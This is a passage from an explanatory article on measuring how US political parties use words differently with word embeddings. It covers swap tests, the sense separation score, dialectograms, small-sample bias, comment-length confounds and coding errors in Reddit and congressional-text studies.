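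To illustrate how much the choice matters with an invented example, suppose each party uses "settlement" four times, each time to mean either the end of a lawsuit or a village. Uses with the same meaning have identical vectors, and the vectors for the two meanings are 0.8 apart.

| Measure | Democrats 3 lawsuits, 1 village; Republicans 1 lawsuit, 3 villages | Both parties 2 lawsuits, 2 villages |
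|---|---:|---:|
| Cosine distance between averages | 0.29 | 0 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.40 | 0 |
| Average pairwise distance | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Average minimum distance | 0 | 0 |

In the uneven case, two of the four Democratic occurrences must move 0.8 to match the Republican ones, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.40. Average pairwise distance is high even when the parties use the word identically, because it also reflects the word's own ambiguity. Average minimum distance stays at zero in both cases because each party uses both meanings, so every occurrence has a counterpart in the other party. It would rise only if one party had a use that the other lacked. A measure of this kind is suited to finding uses distinct to one party, while Wasserstein or cosine distance is better for measuring differences in emphasis.

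### The swap test

Nobody knows the true distance between two parties' uses of "freedom", so real party text provides no correct answer to check a measurement against. To create text with known differences, Enggaard and colleagues copied an earlier version of their r/Republican collection, about half the size of the final one, and swapped certain words with each other in the copy.

They divided the vocabulary into ten bands by frequency and drew 30 pairs of words from each band, 600 words in all, or about 11% of the vocabulary. Both words in a pair had to be the same part of speech. They then assigned each pair a degree of swap, from 10% to 100% in steps of ten. If "budget" and "border" were a pair with a degree of 40%, 40% of the uses of each word in the copy would become the other word.

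The researchers trained vectors on the original and the copy, measured each word's distance, and checked whether words with a higher degree of swap had larger distances. The table gives the rank correlation between degree of swap and distance, which would be 0 if they were unrelated. The researchers aligned the static vectors with Procrustes. The contextual model is a compact version of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, trained for 20 extra rounds on the Reddit text.

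| Vectors | Measure | All words | Swapped words only |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GloVe | Cosine distance | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| GloVe | Difference in 30 nearest neighbours | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Word2vec | Cosine distance | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Word2vec | Difference in 30 nearest neighbours | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Contextual, averaged | Cosine distance | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Contextual, averaged | Difference in 30 nearest neighbours | 0.43 | 0.72 |
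| Contextual, all occurrences | Wasserstein distance | 0.34 | 0.60 |

GloVe's rank correlation of 0.54 is close to the maximum possible here. About 89% of the words were never swapped, so they all tie at a true degree of zero, while their measured distances put them in an arbitrary order. With that many ties, even a perfect measure would reach only √(1 − 0.89³) ≈ 0.54. Nearly all of that score comes from distinguishing swapped words from unswapped ones. The column for swapped words alone shows how well a measure ranks the degree of swap, and cosine distance does this very well with static vectors.

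Wasserstein distance did worse than cosine distance despite using much more information. Enggaard and colleagues found that it falls as the clouds get larger, so they calculated it on 20 samples of 75 occurrences from each text and averaged the results. The sampling may have reduced precision. Two further measures looked for a single direction or boundary separating the two texts as a whole. With static vectors, their correlations were 0.08 or less, too low to be useful. This makes sense because random swaps don't shift words in a common direction.

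Enggaard and colleagues also asked whether the vectors could identify a word's partner. A word should translate to itself if it was swapped less than half the time, and to its partner if it was swapped more than half the time.

| Vectors | Unswapped words correct | Swapped less than 50% | Swapped more than 50% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GloVe, Procrustes | 100% | 92.1% | 93.7% |
| Word2vec, Procrustes | 100% | 94.6% | 94.3% |
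| GloVe, canonical correlation | 99.6% | 82.5% | 80.0% |
| Contextual, averaged | 100% | 99.2% | 0.7% |

The averaged contextual vectors translated almost every word to itself, regardless of how heavily it had been swapped. They therefore got the lightly swapped words right and nearly all the heavily swapped ones wrong. On real text from r/Democrats and r/Republican, they also produced no mistranslations, but because they failed to detect most heavy swaps in the test, this result is not evidence that the parties use words the same way.

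The test is much easier than the real task, as the researchers acknowledge. Apart from the swaps, the two texts were the same comments by the same people. Real party forums differ in topics, writers and events, and each difference increases the distance between the two parties' vectors for a word, even when both use it in the same way. A near-maximum score on the swap test therefore doesn't predict how many false alarms to expect on Reddit.

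The swaps are also cruder than most partisan differences. A fully swapped "budget" appears in sentences about something else, whereas both parties use "election integrity" to talk about elections. Enggaard and colleagues also warn that the test is a poor way to choose some settings. For instance, counting only very close neighbours probably makes swaps easier to detect without helping on real text. The results are better evidence for preferring one measure over another than for trusting any particular distance.

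### Whether newer encoders do better

The swap test used a contextual model from 2019, and no published study appears to have repeated the full test, including the search for partners, with a newer model. The closest later experiment, in *Analyzing Semantic Change through Lexical Replacements* (Periti, Cassotti and colleagues, 2024), helps explain why the partners were so hard to find.

In one experiment, researchers replaced words in ordinary sentences, turning "the cat was purring loudly" into "the chair was purring loudly", and measured the distance between the vectors for "chair" and "cat" in that position. If the context determined the vector, the two would be close. The distance shrank in the later layers, where context has more influence, when the replacement was a synonym, but it stayed high in every layer when the replacement was random. BERT and two related models still represented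 "chair" largely as a chair, because what they had learned in training outweighed the surrounding sentence.

Periti and colleagues also made an artificial collection of texts in which random replacements changed the use of 46 English words to different degrees. Distances between averaged BERT vectors ranked the words by degree of change fairly well, but grouping the occurrences into separate meanings mostly failed. Their explanation is that the distance reflects the model's difficulty with an unexpected context, so it can show that a word's use has changed but not what the word now means. Partisan uses should cause less difficulty than artificial ones such as a purring chair, because the model's training text probably included both parties' language. This problem may therefore be smaller on real political text, but these experiments don't test that.

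Goworek and Dubossarsky tested newer encoders in seven languages against human ratings of how much words changed over time. With general-purpose multilingual encoders, including the recent mmBERT, the cosine distance between averages correlated with the ratings at about 0.35. With XL-LEXEME, an encoder trained specifically to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the correlation was 0.64. Compressing the vectors and then using a version of average minimum distance that pairs occurrences one to one raised it to 0.69. The same two changes raised the correlation for the general-purpose encoders from about 0.35 to 0.53, so a better measure can make up for part of the gap between encoders.

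Those ratings measure how words' dictionary meanings changed over time, so they don't show whether XL-LEXEME would detect a partisan difference in a word's associations. An encoder trained to recognise when two uses share a meaning might ignore such a difference in a word like "lockdown", which has the same dictionary meaning for both parties.

Large language models now make a more realistic swap test possible. *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* describes work that uses them to write example sentences for a specified sense of a word, which gives researchers test data with known labels. For party language, a model could write some sentences that use "election integrity" to mean access to the polls and others that use it to mean keeping out illegitimate ballots. Researchers could then mix the two in known proportions and see which encoders and measures recover those proportions.

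## Sense separation, step by step

In the swap test, cosine distance did very well at ranking words by how much their use had changed. But on the real text of r/Democrats and r/Republican, it placed "settlement", "sheet", "airline" and "captain" among the 25 words with the largest differences. Enggaard and colleagues designed sense separation to rank such words lower.

### Why rare and ambiguous words come out on top

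Across the 5,738 words the two forums share, cosine distance has a rank correlation of −0.51 with word frequency, so rare words tend to have larger distances. Sampling is a likelier cause than Democrats and Republicans differing most over the words they use least. Two people who each toss a coin ten times often get quite different shares of heads, but this hardly ever happens when they each toss it ten thousand times. Similarly, two small samples of a word's neighbours tend to differ more than two large ones, even if both communities use the word identically.

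Enggaard and colleagues tried to remove this correlation with frequency. GloVe gives less weight in training to pairs of words that seldom occur together. When they switched that weighting off, the correlation disappeared, but the share of mistranslated words rose from 11% to 67%, so they switched it back on.

Words with several dictionary meanings are a separate problem, and Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, help explain it. Using a simplified mathematical model of text, they proved that the vector for a word with two meanings is roughly a weighted average of the vectors that the meanings would have if they were separate words. The weights are the shares of use. For "settlement",

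vector ≈ a × lawsuit vector + (1 − a) × village vector

where a is the share of uses that refer to lawsuits. To check this, Arora and colleagues merged random pairs of words in Wikipedia into artificial ambiguous ones, as if "budget" and "violin" were a single word. With 1,000 merged pairs, the GloVe vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the predicted ones. With 30,000 pairs it was 0.77.

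Now suppose the lawsuit share is a₁ in one community and a₂ in the other. Subtracting one vector from the other gives

difference ≈ (a₁ − a₂) × (lawsuit vector − village vector)

The difference is zero only if the two shares are equal. Users of both forums wrote about both kinds of settlement, but in different proportions, which was enough to produce a large cosine distance. Enggaard and colleagues saw the same pattern with "chamber" (echo chambers and chambers of commerce), "viral" (viral loads and viral videos) and "reid" (the surname of both the broadcaster Joy Reid and the senator Harry Reid).

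But differences in proportion can be politically interesting. Users of r/Republican wrote relatively more about a metaphorical "flood" of illegal immigration, while users of r/Democrats wrote relatively more about floods of water. A score that discounts "settlement" may discount "flood" for the same reason.

### Calculating the score

The calculation starts from one focal word and two aligned sets of vectors, with each vector scaled to length 1. In an invented example, "freedom" has the vector (1, 0) in Republican text and (0, 1) in Democratic text. The cosine distance between the two vectors is 1.

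The offset is the Republican vector minus the Democratic one, here (1, −1). The next step is to project all the other words onto it:

projection = (dot product of the word's vector and the offset) ÷ (length of the offset)

A positive projection means the word is closer to the Republican "freedom" than to the Democratic one. A negative projection means the reverse, and a word at zero is equally close to both. Every word has a vector in each space, so it has two projections.

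The researcher then returns to the text and counts which words occur near "freedom" more often than chance would predict. For each word in each corpus, the test is

(count of the pair × total of all co-occurrence counts) ÷ (focal word's total × other word's total) > 1

This test is equivalent to requiring positive pointwise mutual information. (Enggaard and colleagues' printed formula multiplies the focal word's total by itself, evidently a slip, since their text describes the version above.) Only words that pass in one corpus and fail in the other count towards the score. If "firearm" passes only in the Republican text and "contraception" only in the Democratic text, both words count.

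| Word | Republican vector | Democratic vector | Republican projection | Democratic projection | Average |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| firearm | (0.96, 0.28) | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.481 | 0.141 | 0.311 |
| contraception | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.28, 0.96) | −0.141 | −0.481 | −0.311 |

The Republican projection of "firearm", for instance, is (0.96 − 0.28) ÷ √2 = 0.481. The score is the difference between the two groups' means:

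sense separation = (mean of the Republican-only words) − (mean of the Democratic-only words)

With one word in each group, the score is 0.311 − (−0.311) = 0.622. Swapping the parties reverses both the offset and the order of subtraction, so the score stays the same.

We add "speech", which has an average projection of −0.311, to the Republican-only words, and "marriage", which has one of 0.311, to the Democratic-only words. Each group's mean is now 0, and so is the score. The two vectors for "freedom" haven't changed, so their cosine distance is still 1.

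Something similar should happen with "settlement". Words such as "lawsuit" and "village" probably occur near it more often than chance would predict in both forums. If so, the calculation excludes them. The words left over for each forum could relate to either dictionary meaning, and their projections would partly cancel.

The score can also be high when the distance is tiny. If the two vectors for "freedom" move to (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), their cosine distance falls from 1 to 0.04. The offset shrinks to (0.2, −0.2) but points the same way. With "firearm" and "contraception" unchanged, the score is still 0.622, because each projection divides by the offset's length. Sense separation therefore measures how cleanly the two groups of words separate along a difference in use, however small that difference is.

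### Reading a dialectogram

A dialectogram plots the two projections against each other. In the dialectogram for "republican", each dot is another word. Its horizontal position is its projection in the r/Republican space, and its vertical position is its projection in the r/Democrats space. The offset points towards r/Republican's use of "republican".

| Quadrant | What a word there is associated with | Examples for "republican" |
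|---|---|---|
| Upper right | r/Republican's use, in both spaces | candidates, hopeful, constructive, misunderstood |
| Lower left | r/Democrats' use, in both spaces | filth, treasonous, brainwash |
| Lower right | Each community's own use | gop, goldwater, maga |
| Upper left | The other community's use | democrats, leftist, pelosi |

People in r/Republican characteristically use "republican" when weighing up their own candidates, as with "hopeful", while people in r/Democrats use it with insults such as "filth". The upper right also contains "post", "sub" and "comment". Enggaard and colleagues read a sample of the comments and found that these words came from users discussing the r/Republican forum itself, so part of that community's "characteristic use" of "republican" refers to the forum.

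"Pelosi" is in the upper left because Nancy Pelosi is an ally to users of r/Democrats and an opponent to users of r/Republican. Users of r/Democrats write about her somewhat as users of r/Republican write about Republicans, while r/Republican comments about her resemble what r/Democrats users write about Republicans. Each community's "Pelosi" is therefore nearer to the other community's "republican". The same reversal makes "republican" mistranslate to "democrat" between the two forums.

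Words near the centre, such as "say", may be unrelated to the focal word or related to it in the same way in both forums. Positions are relative, so a word in the lower left can still occur near "republican" in r/Republican, just less characteristically.

To keep the plot readable, Enggaard and colleagues showed only words that occur near the focal word at least once in either corpus, and left out "be", "do" and "have". When one forum used a word much more than the other, a small group of common, generic words tended to appear close to it on that forum's side, which made the plot lopsided. To correct this, the researchers found the direction along which each set of vectors varied most with word frequency and removed it before alignment. This centred the plots, but cosine distance still correlated with frequency.

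The score is based on the average of a word's two projections, which gives its position along only one of the plot's two diagonals, the line from lower left to upper right. A word far into the upper left, with projections of −0.4 and 0.4, averages to zero. The score therefore misses much of the communities' disagreement about where a word belongs, which the "pelosi" quadrant shows.

The same projection works for a group of words. Enggaard and colleagues averaged the offsets of US politicians' names, reversing any offset that pointed the opposite way from the average, then recalculated the average and projected the politicians onto it. They used this to compare the forums' warmth towards Romney and Trump. Shared names caused problems, because "Sarah Huckabee Sanders" overlaps with both "Sarah Palin" and "Bernie Sanders", and the model has one vector for everyone called Sanders.

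A dialectogram can't show whether a writer endorses an association. Someone who says that Republicans are not treasonous also puts "treasonous" near "republican". Enggaard and colleagues point out that if such denials were common, "not" should appear in the same part of the plot. This is a reasonable but indirect check, and reading a few dozen of the comments would be better.

### Detecting a difference and grading it

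Sense separation has a rank correlation of 0.16 with word frequency, compared with −0.51 for cosine distance, so it mostly avoids cosine distance's tendency to give rarer words higher scores. A weak correlation alone doesn't make it a good measure, since random scores would also be uncorrelated with frequency.

The change in ambiguous words is more informative. "Settlement", "sheet", "viral" and "bell" are among the 100 words with the highest cosine distances but not among the 100 with the highest sense separation. "Race", "right" and "spur" are on both lists. One community may use "race" to write about ethnicity and the other to write about elections, or the score may have failed to filter the word out.

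The swap test gives the only direct comparison. The numbers below are rank correlations with the degree of swap.

| Vectors | Cosine distance, all words | Sense separation, all words | Cosine distance, swapped words only | Sense separation, swapped words only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GloVe | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Word2vec | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Contextual, averaged | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.39 |

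Sense separation with static vectors does as well as cosine distance over all words, where the score mostly reflects how well a method tells swapped words from unswapped ones. It does much worse than cosine distance among the swapped words alone. Enggaard and colleagues conclude that it is better at detecting whether a word's use differs than at measuring how much.

This may be because the sense separation formula divides out the length of a word's offset. A word that trades 80% of its uses with another has a longer offset, and so a larger cosine distance, than one that trades 20%. But trading more uses can raise the sense separation score only by changing the offset's direction or which words pass the co-occurrence test. A higher score for "liberal" than for "gun" therefore doesn't show that the parties are further apart on "liberal".

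With contextual vectors, sense separation did poorly on both counts, so nothing in these results supports using the two together.

### The co-occurrence test

The method depends heavily on the lists of words unique to each side, and the rule for drawing them up is crude. A word with a ratio of 1.01 in one forum and 0.99 in the other counts as unique to the first, with the same weight as a word with ratios of 20 and 0.

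The ratio also doesn't reflect how much evidence supports it. Damani (2013), in *Improving Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI) by Incorporating Significant Co-occurrence*, identifies this as one of the main weaknesses of pointwise mutual information. For example, suppose a focal word occurs 100 times, the minimum in the Reddit vocabulary, and a second word would appear near 0.5% of those occurrences by chance. The expected count is 0.5, so a single sentence containing both words gives a ratio of 2 and puts the second word on the list.

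Damani adds a safety margin to the expected count:

margin = √(focal word's count) × √(−ln δ ÷ 2)

Here δ is an upper limit on the probability of exceeding the margin by chance. At δ = 0.05, the second factor is 1.22. The rare focal word now needs 13 co-occurrences instead of one. For a focal word that occurs 10,000 times, the expected count is 50 and the requirement rises from 51 to 173. The correction improved the match with human judgments about which words go together in all eight collections tested, usually by a few hundredths. Counting documents instead of occurrences improved it further in seven of them. On Reddit, that would mean counting comments, so that one long comment couldn't put a word on the list by itself.

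Another option is to test the difference between the forums directly. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021) presents a measure of how much more likely a set of context words is to appear near one group of target words than near another. The measure is approximately the logarithm of an odds ratio, a standard statistic with known confidence intervals. If it were applied to one target word in two corpora, a word like "firearm" would stay on the Republican list only if it was significantly more common near "freedom" in the Republican forum than in the other one. Nobody seems to have tried either repair with sense separation.

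### What a score of zero would mean

Enggaard and colleagues don't report what score to expect for a word that both communities use in the same way, but it is probably above zero. Suppose someone splits a single forum's comments at random into two halves, and "court" happens to fall near "settlement" more often in the first half. This can put "court" on the first half's list of unique words, and it also pulls that half's vector for "settlement" towards "court". "Court" then lies on the expected side of the offset, so the score rises above zero even though usage doesn't differ.

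The swap test is a very weak check for this problem, because an unswapped word had nearly the same neighbours in both texts and few words could have entered the lists by chance.

A permutation test would provide the missing baseline. Liu, Medlar and Głowacka (2021), in *Statistically Significant Detection of Semantic Shifts using Contextual Word Embeddings*, applied one to comments from a Reddit forum for Liverpool football fans. "Shovel" appeared 5 times in the comments from 2011 to 2013 and 35 times in 2017, and the cosine distance between its average vectors for the two periods was 0.104. They pooled the 40 occurrences, split them at random into groups of 5 and 35, recalculated the distance, and repeated this thousands of times. The distance was 0.104 or more in 2.12% of the random splits, which gives a p-value of 0.0212.

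That would normally count as significant, but "shovel" was one of 97 words tested, and some were bound to look unusual by chance. Liu and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the words that pass. It raised the p-value for "shovel" to 0.0605, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The Reddit comparison of the parties covers 5,738 words, so an uncorrected 5% cut-off could let through about 287 words that the parties use the same way.

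The correction makes the test miss some real changes. Liu and colleagues also planted 500 changes, some too small for any method to detect, in artificial texts with a shared vocabulary of about 31,000 words. The corrected test returned fewer than 190 words per run, but nearly all of them had really changed. Precision in the top 177 never fell below 0.96, compared with 0.86 when they ranked words by distance and used the best possible frequency cut-off.

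Their method needs a vector for every occurrence, which GloVe doesn't provide. For sense separation, a researcher would have to shuffle comments (or, better, whole users) between the forums, then retrain and realign the vectors each time. A hundred rounds would be feasible, but the smallest possible p-value for a word would be about 0.01. Under the correction, no word would be significant unless at least 1,148 of the 5,738 words reached that value.

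Copying what Robinette and colleagues did for nearest-neighbour lists would be more practical. They split each party's newsletters into random halves and trained a model on each half to see how much two lists differ through sampling alone. Sense separation scores from such halves, grouped by word frequency, would show how high a score has to be before it deserves attention.

No one appears to have published that baseline, or any independent test of the measure, since Enggaard and colleagues introduced it. The two most similar studies from 2026, by Yitzchak and colleagues on Reddit and by Robinette and colleagues on Congress, both use cosine distance to measure the gap between the parties. The evidence for sense separation so far comes from one artificial test and one pair of forums.

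## How the measures mislead and which checks catch it

The distance between a word's two party vectors can overstate or understate how differently the parties use it. Causes include too little text and coding errors such as a misplaced plus sign.

### Small samples look different

Suppose a word has 100 possible neighbours, all equally likely in both parties' text. A researcher counts n neighbours on the Democratic side and m on the Republican side, then takes the cosine distance between the two lists of counts. The parties use the word identically, so the distance ought to be 0. On average, it is roughly

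distance ≈ 1 − √( n ÷ (n + 99) × m ÷ (m + 99) )

Even when two communities use a word identically, chance gives each list too many of some neighbours and too few of others. These errors lengthen both vectors without raising their dot product, so the cosine drops below 1. The resulting distance is the noise floor.

| Democratic neighbours counted | Republican neighbours counted | Noise floor |
|---:|---:|---:|
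| 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.29 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 700 | 0.34 |

The floor depends mostly on the smaller sample. With 100 neighbours on one side, collecting ten times as many on the other lowers the floor only from 0.32 to 0.29. Vectors from word2vec or GloVe don't follow this formula exactly, but they usually have the same problem with rare words.

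*Outta Control* (Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall, 2017) measured the effect in English fiction by drawing 30 random samples from books published in 1999 and computing word vectors from each. Words don't change meaning between samples from the same year, so any distance between a word's vectors was noise. With raw counts, the correlation between a word's frequency and this distance was −0.915, so rarer words appeared to change more. Weighting the counts by positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI) weakened the correlation to −0.295, but compressing the PPMI table with singular value decomposition strengthened it to −0.793, because compression distorts rare words' vectors more. Word2vec gave similar results.

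Researchers shuffled a century of fiction between decades, so that each "decade" held text from all of them. The correlation between word frequency and measured change was −0.747 in the shuffled text and −0.748 in the real text. Hamilton and colleagues had proposed, as a law of semantic change, that common words change more slowly than rare ones. On this evidence, most of that pattern came from the method. Average distances were still larger in the real text than in the shuffled text, so the vectors did pick up some real change.

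Enggaard and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tracked their two Reddit forums over time. They divided the comments into 19 periods and built à la carte vectors for each. The median distance in a period correlated at −0.98 with the number of words posted. Taken at face value, this would mean differences in usage almost always shrank when people wrote more.

In the congressional newsletters, Republicans use "illegal" seven times more often than Democrats do. The Democratic vector for the word moved by an average of 0.71 from one year to the next, while its nearest Republican neighbour was always "immigrant", "immigration" or "alien". Robinette and colleagues attribute the Democratic movement to sparse, inconsistent use rather than a change in meaning. Words used this unevenly need special care because the imbalance also raises the floor. The last two rows of the table both have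 800 neighbours in total, but the floor is 0.20 when the parties contribute equally and 0.34 when one contributes seven times as many as the other.

The Wasserstein distance is also too high in small samples. In the earlier example, the two meanings of "settlement" were 0.8 apart. Suppose both parties use each meaning exactly half the time, so the true distance between them is 0. One party's sample will still often contain more uses about lawsuits than the other's by chance, and these differences don't average out to 0 because a distance can't be negative. The average measured distance is 0.22 with four uses from each party, 0.05 with 75, and 0.01 with 1,000.

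Averaging the distances from 20 samples of 75 uses, as Enggaard and colleagues did, stops common words from looking closer than rare ones. The average is still biased upward, because all 20 distances tend to be too high.

Hung (2026) explains in *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias* why bootstrapping, which resamples the data with replacement to obtain a margin of error, doesn't remove the bias either. Each resample starts from data that already contain the chance differences and adds more, so the margin surrounds a number that is too high. Adding data also shrinks the bias more slowly when the vectors have more dimensions. In ten dimensions, halving the error can take about 1,000 times as much data. Contextual vectors have hundreds of dimensions, although they don't fill them evenly.

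Cosine and Euclidean distances between average vectors have the same weakness, as Green, Hobbs and colleagues (2025) show in *Measuring Distances in High Dimensional Spaces*. They trace the bias to uncertainty in the vectors themselves and offer a correction. For squared Euclidean distance the mechanism is simple:

average measured distance² = true distance² + (variance ÷ n) + (variance ÷ m)

If a word's occurrences have a variance of 1 around each party's average, 30 occurrences per party add 0.067 to the squared distance between the two averages, while 3,000 per party add only 0.0007.

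Such a bias can change a historical conclusion. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, studied the words members of Congress used between 1873 and 2016. Standard measures overstated the gap between the parties because speakers choose from a huge vocabulary and use any one phrase rarely. After correcting for this, they found that partisanship stayed low and fairly constant for more than a century, then rose sharply in the early 1990s. They measured word choice rather than word vectors, but the same statistical problem affects both.

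Repeated averaging can make noise look like a strong effect. The Word Embedding Association Test, a common measure of stereotypes in word vectors, compares how close two groups of words (such as male and female names) are to two groups of attribute words (such as career and family terms). It averages each word's similarities to the attributes, then divides the difference between the groups by the spread of those averages. Averages vary less than the original similarities, so the result can look large even when the underlying differences are small.

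Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, simulated 16 target words and 16 attributes with no bias. About 38% of the 10,000 simulations gave a score at least as extreme as their example score of 1.27, a value that looks like a strong effect. They recommend comparing the attributes with neutral control words, including ordinary words about people. For instance, a researcher who claims that Republican text ties "democrats" to insults should show that the insults are closer to that word than neutral descriptions of people are.

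### Shorter comments can look like a political shift

Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found that changes in comment length produced most of an apparent political trend. Their measure compares whole comments rather than single-word vectors.

The trend came from Liu's earlier study of two question-and-answer forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal, from 2019 to 2025. The study used flair to identify users' politics and measured the average cosine similarity between comments in each group. Similarity among right-leaning users in r/AskConservatives had been falling, but after December 2022 it rose above the earlier trend by 0.0081. Similarity among left-leaning users in r/AskALiberal changed much less. Only conservatives seemed to have begun writing more alike after the release of ChatGPT.

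The study had represented each comment by the average of its word vectors from DeBERTa, a contextual model not specifically trained to compare sentences. These comment vectors point in nearly the same direction, so even two random comments have a cosine similarity of 0.924. To isolate the effect of length, Liu and Shu cut 20,000 long comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, which kept the writers and topics the same. The average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, an increase of 0.064, which is eight times the supposed political break.

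The average length of right-leaning comments in r/AskConservatives fell from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stabilised. Their similarity therefore fell and then levelled off too. A model that extends the earlier decline beyond 2022 predicts a further fall, so the steady similarity looks like a sudden rise by comparison.

Liu and Shu then ran a placebo test. They replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, drawn from all groups and all months. This kept the pattern of lengths but removed any connection with ideology or date. They repeated this 50 times, recalculating the difference between the conservative and liberal shifts each time. The placebo comments reproduced 81% of the original difference on average, and the difference was statistically significant in 58% of the runs. In a separate simulation, they cut one fixed pool of comments to the observed lengths,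 which reproduced 78% of the original difference.

The original result had held up under several statistical designs, but they all used the same faulty series of similarities, so their agreement couldn't show that the series measured what people were saying.

Comparing only comments of similar length solved the problem. When Liu and Shu calculated similarity within five length bands and weighted the bands equally, the difference between conservatives and liberals was no longer significant with any of the three encoders they tried. Switching encoders would not have been enough, because BGE, a model trained to compare sentences, was even more sensitive to length than DeBERTa in the cutting test, although mpnet, another such model, was hardly affected.

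When vectors all point the same way, a popular remedy is to subtract their average and rescale the results to length 1. Liu and Shu show that this can reverse a real effect. They reanalysed an experiment in which short stories written with AI suggestions were more alike than stories written without them. The AI-assisted stories lay closer to the overall average, so subtracting it left them with short vectors. Rescaling magnified the noise in these vectors, which made the AI-assisted stories appear less alike than the others.

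Comment length affects word vectors less directly, but it can still distort the comparison. Enggaard and colleagues counted neighbours up to ten words away, but in a six-word comment a word has at most five. If one forum's comments are shorter, its words have fewer neighbours and noisier vectors. Length can also affect contextual vectors, which depend on the rest of the comment. A researcher can check for this by sampling comments of matching lengths from both parties and measuring the distances again.

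### When the distance is real but the reading is wrong

Large samples don't help when the text really differs, but for a reason the researcher hasn't considered.

Words with several meanings, such as "sheet" and "settlement", can produce a distance between the parties just because each party uses the meanings in different proportions. Suppose that 70% of one party's uses of "settlement" and 40% of the other's refer to lawsuits, and that the word's two meanings are 0.8 apart. The distance between the parties' average vectors is then 0.11, close to the 0.14 that Yitzchak and colleagues measured for "wars". To check for this, researchers can label a sample of uses by meaning and then weight the two parties' samples to contain the same mix, which would reduce the distance to 0 in this example.

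Joining full names into single words before training, such as "bernie_sanders", distinguishes Bernie Sanders from Sarah Huckabee Sanders. It doesn't help when a writer uses only the surname they share.

Treating a phrase as one word can also hide a difference in phrasing. In the 2021 newsletters, 64% of Republican uses of "integrity" were in the phrase "election integrity", compared with 17% of Democratic uses. Democrats more often wrote "the integrity of our elections". The two phrases can mean the same thing but give "integrity" different neighbours. Robinette and colleagues kept "election" and "integrity" as separate words because joining them would have missed many Democratic uses. But part of the measured distance may come from grammar rather than politics.

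Topic is harder to separate from attitude, and one week's news can look like a change in political language. Liu and Shu chose 30 US political events in advance and measured how similar comments from different discussion threads were around each one. Similarity rose in the week of an event and the week after, and the effect was gone by the sixth. But comments within the same thread became no more alike, so people had probably converged on a subject rather than on a way of talking about it.

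The newsletters have the same problem. The Democratic neighbours of "trust" include "public land" and "blind", which come from land trusts and blind trusts rather than confidence in elections. Robinette and colleagues accept that some of their distances may reflect topic rather than framing.

Webson and colleagues trained word vectors to keep policy topic but not party, which can help separate what a word refers to from its partisan connotation. But this method needs topic labels, and a broad label such as "immigration" can still cover different subjects. A simpler check is to compare only passages about the same bill or court case. If the distance between the parties' uses of a word then disappears, it probably arose because they were talking about different things.

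Negation can have the opposite effect and hide a disagreement. In 2021 the distance for "stolen" in the newsletters was nearly at its lowest, although Democrats denied that the election had been stolen while Republicans either asserted or denied it. The assertion and the denial share most of their words. Robinette and colleagues also removed common function words before training, and standard lists of such words usually include "not". If theirs did, "the election was stolen" and "the election was not stolen" would both become "election stolen".

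Keeping "not" in the training text helps only a little, because it is one context word among many. Researchers can mark negated words before training, so that "not stolen" is treated as a separate item from "stolen". A simple rule can't handle "nobody stole the election" or "the stolen-election lie", so reading the sentences is more reliable.

In Liu and Shu's sample, 19.5% of replies between left-leaning and right-leaning users quoted the comment they answered, compared with about 14% of replies within a side. Enggaard and colleagues deleted marked quotations, but this misses phrases that a writer repeats without marking them, including those repeated sarcastically.

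### Unstable training and faulty code

Training word2vec or GloVe involves random choices, which depend on a number called the seed. Changing the seed changes the vectors, sometimes enough to alter a word's neighbours or the distance between the two parties' vectors for it. Enggaard and colleagues preferred GloVe partly because earlier work had found it more stable than word2vec.

Suppose five runs on the same text, each with a different random seed, give "trust" distances of 0.41, 0.55, 0.38, 0.52 and 0.44, with an average of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.07. A researcher who used only the second seed might rank "trust" above a word with a stable distance of 0.50, even though the average for "trust" is lower. Robinette and colleagues used one fixed seed, so anyone can reproduce their vectors exactly. But they acknowledge that they didn't test whether other seeds would give the same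 result.

Coding errors can be worse because a wrong program gives the same wrong answer every time. In *Simple dynamic word embeddings for mapping perceptions in the public sphere*, Gillani and Levy (2019) built a model that gave each word a general vector plus an offset for each decade, day or city. They applied it to historical American text and used it to look for bias against refugees on talk radio. When they later reused the code for another project, they found errors that invalidated the published results. They corrected the paper and added an explanation of the errors.

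The program had three errors that didn't stop it from running. A missing setting made it average all four numbers in the vectors (0.2, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.8), returning 0.5 instead of the average vector (0.3, 0.7). A plus sign between two Python lists joined them instead of adding their values, so (0.2, 0.6) and (0.1, −0.1) gave (0.2, 0.6, 0.1, −0.1) instead of (0.3, 0.5). The program also looked up some words one place away from their true position in the vocabulary, so it used the vectors of other words.

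Checking the nearest neighbours of a few ordinary words would have exposed the problem. In the original model, the neighbours of "love" included "campaigning", "sapporo" and "pediatric", while in the corrected model they included "joy", "affection" and "delight". The neighbours of "refugees" included "vein", "peoria" and "chinchilla" in the original model, and "migrants" and "immigrants" in the corrected one.

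Gillani and Levy had missed the errors partly because the results looked plausible. Their scores for gender and ethnic bias in occupations seemed to follow the shares of women and Asian Americans in the workforce. To plot the scores and workforce figures on one graph, they had subtracted each series' average and divided by its standard deviation, which hid that most of the raw scores had the wrong sign. After the corrections, the gender scores still matched the workforce figures reasonably well, but the ethnic scores did not.

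### A checking procedure

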